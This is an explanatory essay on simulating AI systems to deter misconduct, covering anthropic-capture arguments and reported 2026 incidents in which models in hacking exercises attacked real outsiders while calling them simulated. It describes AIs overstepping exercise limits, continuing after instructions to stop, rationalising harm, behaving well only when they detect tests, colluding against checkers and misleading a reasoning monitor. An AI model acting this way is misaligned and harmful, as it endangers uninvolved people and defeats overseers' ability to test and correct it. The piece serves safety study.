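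Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can use a safer arrangement that earns them $10,000 each if the robot cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it steals. Full trust is now better for her only if

20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) ≥ 10*q* − 25(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be at least 75/85, or 88.2 per cent. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason not to go below this. At that rate, Alice makes about $5,900 on average, more than the cost of simulating. In equilibrium, Bob usually submits this robot but submits one that always steals 8 per cent of the time. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without looking.

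Unpredictable randomness can also prevent simulation from doing harm. If the woman with the savings account used a randomly generated password, simulating her would reveal only that every password was equally likely. Whether an AI's ability to surprise its simulator is good depends on whether the AI would use it to cheat or to protect something.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can predict simple programs fairly well by reading them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did worse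 on strategies that used random numbers. Running the code would have given the right answer every time for strategies that did not use them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each new match, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more often, but did not do much better than those opponents.

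Reading an opponent's code isn't always very useful. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the programs could read each other's code, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

Models may also cooperate without simulating anyone. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals about how similar two models are can lead them to cooperate. This resembles taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since a model might reason that a similar opponent will probably make the same choice. But the model might instead be copying what people have written about such games.

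More cooperation between AIs is not always desirable. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated more when they had more information about each other. The paper treats this as a warning, because some safety methods rely on AIs checking one another and would not work if the checker cooperated with the AI it was checking.

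### Where real systems may differ

Simulating Bobble's AI is useless if the AI can tell when it is in the sandbox and behaves well only there. Suppose a cheating AI recognises a simulation with probability *r* and never mistakes the real job for one. Even if Alice simulates every time, cheating then earns Bobble 150*r* on average, which exceeds the 25 from cooperating when *r* is above 1/6. Keeping *r* below that threshold is hard, because current models are fairly good at picking out invented test scenes when asked. The AI must also not learn the result of the simulation, or it could do the opposite, as in the diagonal argument.

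Repeated tests help if the AI can't tell them from deployment. In a model from *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a developer may test an agent several times and deploys it only if it never misbehaves in a test. Even an agent with bad aims then has a reason to behave well most of the time, because misbehaving in a test would prevent its deployment. But an agent that could tell when it had been deployed could behave well in every test and misbehave afterwards.

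Alice also needs to know that the AI she simulated is the one that will manage her money. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. A trusted third party could prevent this in simple cases. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Alice and Bob each give a third party, Cecile, a program that decides how much of its owner's money to donate to a charity. Cecile runs the simulations and makes the donations herself. The programs receive only a list of numbers from earlier simulations, so they can't tell which run is real. But if the programs had to make the donations from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build replicas of the banks' systems that the programs couldn't tell from the originals.

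## Should an AI act as though it might be in a simulation?

An AI that can't tell real use from a simulation may have a selfish reason to behave well, because whoever runs the simulation may reward good conduct. This argument works only if many simulations of the AI's situation exist, they look the same from inside as real use, and the simulators reward the conduct that humans want.

The philosopher Adam Elga described an earlier, human version of this problem in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). He imagined a villain on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from a group of philosophers. They have made a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, in a replica of his base, and they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that the villain should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original,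 which gives him a strong reason to surrender.

Rolf Nelson applied similar reasoning to AI on a mailing list in 2007. *How to deter a rogue AI* discusses a version in which a rogue AI wants only to finish a long calculation and would turn the Earth into a computer to do it. People promise that if they build a safe AI instead, they will use it to simulate the rogue one, and will let the copy finish its calculation only if it spares humanity. A real rogue AI that read this promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

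Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it anthropic capture. Matolcsi's *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI* (2024) gives the most detailed later version. In this scenario, a civilisation that has built safe AI and settled much of the universe simulates many societies like ours at the moment when an AI takes over. If the simulated AI commits to leaving humans alone, before it is clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, it receives ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise it gets, at best, a server to run on. Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* considers a wider range of powerful beings, including gods and superintelligences that humans have yet to create. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes "Simulation Theology", a simulation-based worldview that engineers would deliberately give to AIs.

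### How confident should the AI be?

If there are *N* simulated cases for every real one, and the AI can't tell them apart, its credence (degree of belief) that it is in a simulation should be *N*/(*N* + 1). One simulation per real case gives 50 per cent, 19 give 95 per cent and 999 give 99.9 per cent.

The formula assumes that the AI should give each case equal weight. Elga defends this assumption with a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Now suppose they let only one of the two men wake up, the original after heads and the duplicate after tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10 per cent chance. If *a* is the credence that Al would have in being the original if both men woke, this requires

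0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

which is true only when *a* is one half. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who has no idea of the odds is not in the same position as someone who knows that they are even.

Elga applies his principle only to copies that exist in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to think you should be as confident of being a brain in a vat as of being yourself merely because the two would feel the same. Ordinary safety tests meet his condition because the tests and the real uses all exist in the same world. Nelson's proposal doesn't, because the simulations exist only if humans succeeded in building a safe AI, while the real rogue AI exists only if they failed.

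An AI's credence that it is in a simulation can depend heavily on whether it weights each possible world by the number of copies of itself in that world. Suppose it thinks humans had a 1 per cent chance of success and would then have run 1,000 simulations. Without the weighting, its credence stays at 1 per cent, however many simulations people promise to run. With the weighting, its credence is 0.01 × 1,000 / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99), or 91 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which method is right.

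Matolcsi avoids part of this problem by counting other civilisations like ours. If many exist and 1 per cent of them succeed, there really are about ten simulated takeovers for every real one. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that humanity's chance may be far smaller. If success required 75 coin tosses to all go our way, it would happen about once in 4 × 10²² attempts, and the few winners would hardly have the resources to bargain for mercy for everyone else. Matolcsi replies that the relevant figure is the chance that a civilisation roughly like ours succeeds, not our own chance from our present position.

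For tests by today's developers, *N* depends on the situation. If tests are rare among ordinary conversations, the AI should think it is unlikely to be in one. But developers can stage 1,000 fake chances to escape for every real one, and an AI that sees such a chance should then be 99.9 per cent sure that it is fake. If the tests are convincing, the argument is therefore strongest in the rare situations where an AI could do the most damage.

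### When does a penalty outweigh the gain?

Let *q* be the AI's credence in being simulated, *G* what it gains from misconduct if the situation is real, and *L* what it loses if the situation is simulated and the simulators punish it. A selfish AI should behave well if

*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*.

Substituting *q* = *N*/(*N* + 1) reduces this to *NL* > *G*. If the gain from misconduct (*G*) is 1,000 and the penalty (*L*) is 10, deterrence requires more than 100 simulations per real case. If the simulators notice only half of all misconduct, it requires more than 200.

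In Matolcsi's example, an AI that spares humans gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If *q* is the AI's credence that the world is simulated, sparing them is better when 10*q* is more than 1 − *q*, which means *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. *Alignment by default* similarly argues that an AI would probably give up so little by sparing humanity that even a low credence in simulation would be enough reason to do it.

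The AI might lose more than one planet by leaving humans alive, because doing so could delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Competition from aliens might raise the loss to one part in 100 million, which is far more than ten planets. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to a reward of one part in ten million. That is again ten times the loss, so the threshold is still 9 per cent.

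An AI could also try to escape the deterrent by changing itself so that it no longer considered whether it was in a simulation. A commenter on *How to deter a rogue AI* calculated when this would be worthwhile. Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of finishing its calculation if it destroys the Earth and a 95 per cent chance if it doesn't, but no chance if it is in a simulation and destroys the simulated Earth. Ignoring the threat is then worthwhile only if the AI is more than 96 per cent (0.95/0.99) sure that it is not in a simulation.

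Some AIs would never do this calculation. Nelson's blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) lists several that would be "deterrence-proof". One destroys the world before it thinks about simulations. Another has a built-in rule that its world is real, because its makers believed their own world was real. Nelson thought deterrence would probably fail but might still be worth trying.

### Would anyone build these simulations?

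The civilisations Matolcsi has in mind would need only a little of their computing power to run the simulations, since Bostrom's planet-sized computer could simulate every human life in a fraction of a second. The rewards would take up more of their resources. If 1,000 simulated AIs behave well, their simulators owe them 10,000 planets, and in return an AI in some other world may have spared one planet. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for anyone who just wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy lives. He would still accept it, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

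Fidelity is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to use the argument soon. In *Distinguishing test from training*, Soares lists ways a very capable AI could recognise reality. Reality would be the first place large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and the first with far more computing power than the AI uses. If the AI made brilliant trades on a real stock market, people might make a billion trades in response within a day, which simulators could hardly fake. Soares concedes that developers could in principle defeat such checks by tampering with the AI's thoughts. But anyone who understood its mind well enough to do that could probably build a safe AI directly.

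Matolcsi replies that these checks would work against today's developers but not against a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies. Under his rules, an AI also commits misconduct if it checks before committing to spare humans, so it can't safely find out whether it is in a simulation before deciding. This reply works only if the AI takes such simulators seriously while it is still too weak to detect them.

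The premise about rewards is the hardest to support. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would have no particular reason to think its simulators cared how it treated humans, and might just as well imagine an alien who would be upset if it let humans live. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of humans would have more reason than most to simulate this moment in Earth's history. He published his promise partly so that a future AI would read it and expect others to have made the same promise.

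If the AI thinks that some simulators would reward the opposite behaviour, the two incentives partly cancel out. Suppose it would give up one planet by sparing humans in the real world. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is in a simulation whose creators would reward it with ten planets for sparing them, and is otherwise sure that it is real. Sparing them then gains one planet on average and loses 0.9, so it is just worthwhile. If the AI gives another 9 per cent chance to simulators who would reward it with ten planets for killing everyone, sparing humans gains only 0.1 planets on average and loses 0.81, so it is no longer worthwhile.

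### The people inside

A convincing simulation of an AI takeover might contain billions of people who can suffer. If 1,000 simulations each covered one year on an Earth with eight billion conscious inhabitants, they would contain eight trillion person-years of experience, and some or all of the inhabitants might die whenever the AI misbehaved. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that creates and deletes people to make predictions. It is not obvious that humans would be entitled to do the same to deter an AI.

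Matolcsi proposes that everyone the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the humans in the simulation to be imitations without consciousness, or actors from outside it. If the AI would notice the difference, he would use conscious people and give them a happy afterlife.

The simulated AI itself is a harder case. If simulators refused on principle to create conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that it was real and had nothing to fear. More generally, an AI could tell that it was real from anything that decent simulators would refuse to do. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that feels constant misery, which could conclude that no kind simulator would have made it. He would rather lose the power to deter such an AI than create miserable ones.

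Elga's philosophers threaten torture, which Matolcsi rejects as wrong and possibly useless, since a clever AI might refuse to give in to threats. Rewards are more acceptable, unless the AI wants its ten planets for something monstrous. The simulators would then have to offer it a different bargain, and there might be none that both sides could accept.

### When the same belief excuses harm

The belief that it might be in a simulation can deter a selfish AI from harming people, but it can give an AI that cares about people an excuse to harm them. Harming simulated people seems not to count, although it does if they are conscious. An AI that cares only about real paperclips could reason similarly, because destroying humanity gets it more of them if the world is real, and nothing it does affects their number if the world is simulated.

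An AI that cares about people usually can't justify a harmful act on the grounds that it is probably in a simulation, because even a small chance that the people are real can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the AI is 95 per cent sure that its surroundings are simulated. It is considering an act that would gain 1 unit of benefit either way, such as completing a task, but would do 100 units of harm if the people are real. The expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, or five times the gain. The AI would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that its surroundings were simulated before the act was worthwhile.

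If the gain also counts only when the situation is real, the AI's credence makes no difference, because it discounts the gain of 1 and the harm of 100 equally.

Running more simulations therefore deters a selfish AI more, because it raises *NL*, but restrains a caring AI less, because it lowers the expected harm. A developer who convinced an AI that almost everything it saw was simulated would rely more on its fear of the simulators and less on its concern for people.

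### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, an AI model wrongly stated that real people were simulated, and it acted against them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had set several models a hacking exercise. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the models open internet access and turned off some safety filters to measure their capabilities. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

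Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, tried and failed to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It called the people it was targeting "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI initially said it wasn't sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the intended limits in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

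AISI later tried to find out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a model works on a long task, software periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary from which the model continues. The team took a summary from just before a key step in the attack and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the developer and the limits of the exercise.

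With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside the limits and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models were also inconsistent. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on what the models were asked, since only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the team simply asked whether the developer was real.

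Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for saying that the developer was simulated. It often cited the software project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use such assistants. If real and invented developers are equally likely to have such a file, finding one isn't evidence either way. The team identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. One treated agreement between independent sources as a sign of a high-quality simulation, although a lack of contradictions is evidence that the developer was real.

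### A hundred invented exercises

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether the July incident was a fluke. The table shows how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
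|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Here the statements about fabrication were true. Most of the models also considered whether the websites they reached were simulated in more than half of their runs. All except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the sites were real than that they were simulated. So although Mythos 5 attacked in most runs, it did not usually claim that its tool results were fake. But when models attacked, they generally treated the outsiders as an intended part of the exercise.

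GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model might behave differently if it thought the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the July incident for that reason. The model's attacks still broke the limits of the exercise, which applied whether or not the targets were real.

The low rates for newer Claude models may also be misleading. These models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of its runs, so they may have behaved well because they guessed what the testers were looking for. The study covers only hacking exercises and relies heavily on models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how they reach decisions. The investigators suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they didn't have enough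 information about the training to check.

### Anthropic's analysis

Anthropic revised its explanation of similar incidents in its own testing. In July, it reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises, and said the models had apparently believed the targets were part of the simulation. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* criticised this defence, arguing that a model's beliefs need more careful treatment when its reasoning is motivated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed motivated reasoning among the causes. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that covered these cases and a fourth, but not the AISI incident, and said it should not have made such strong claims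 based only on what Claude said it believed.

The assessment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had ignored that it was acting on real systems. The researchers showed each tool result from one incident to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding history, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of reality in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

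The researchers also reran the incident from shortly before the model committed to the attack, adding evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the added evidence. A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped that attack, although in 22 per cent of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

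In one exchange, which closely resembles the worked example above, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most. If the harm were 100 times the gain, even 2 per cent would have been too high to justify going ahead. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers challenged it, it went back to claiming certainty 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

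An internal research model behaved somewhat better. It wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, but stopped attacking as soon as it realised its mistake. This may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

### Deterrent or excuse?

Supporters of anthropic capture can fairly say that these incidents didn't test their argument, because Mythos 5 referred to exercise designers who had planted a target for it to attack, not to simulators who would reward restraint. Models that more often suspected an alignment test had low attack rates, which fits the view that an AI behaves better when it thinks someone is judging its conduct. But those models were also trained differently, and restraint that depends on suspicion could disappear once the AI is confident that nobody is testing it.

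Critics can point out that models have already used talk of simulation to justify harm, even though their evidence should have left them in serious doubt. But this doesn't show that belief in a simulation caused the attacks. In both investigations, researchers changed what Mythos 5 said about reality without much changing what it did, which suggests that the simulation story was at least partly a rationalisation. The argument wouldn't reliably deter an AI that reasons like this either, because it could just as easily talk itself out of believing in simulators who punish misconduct.

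A model's claim that its surroundings are simulated is also weak evidence that they are. OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal real-world traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says that nothing is real. Automated monitors need the same caution, since Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.
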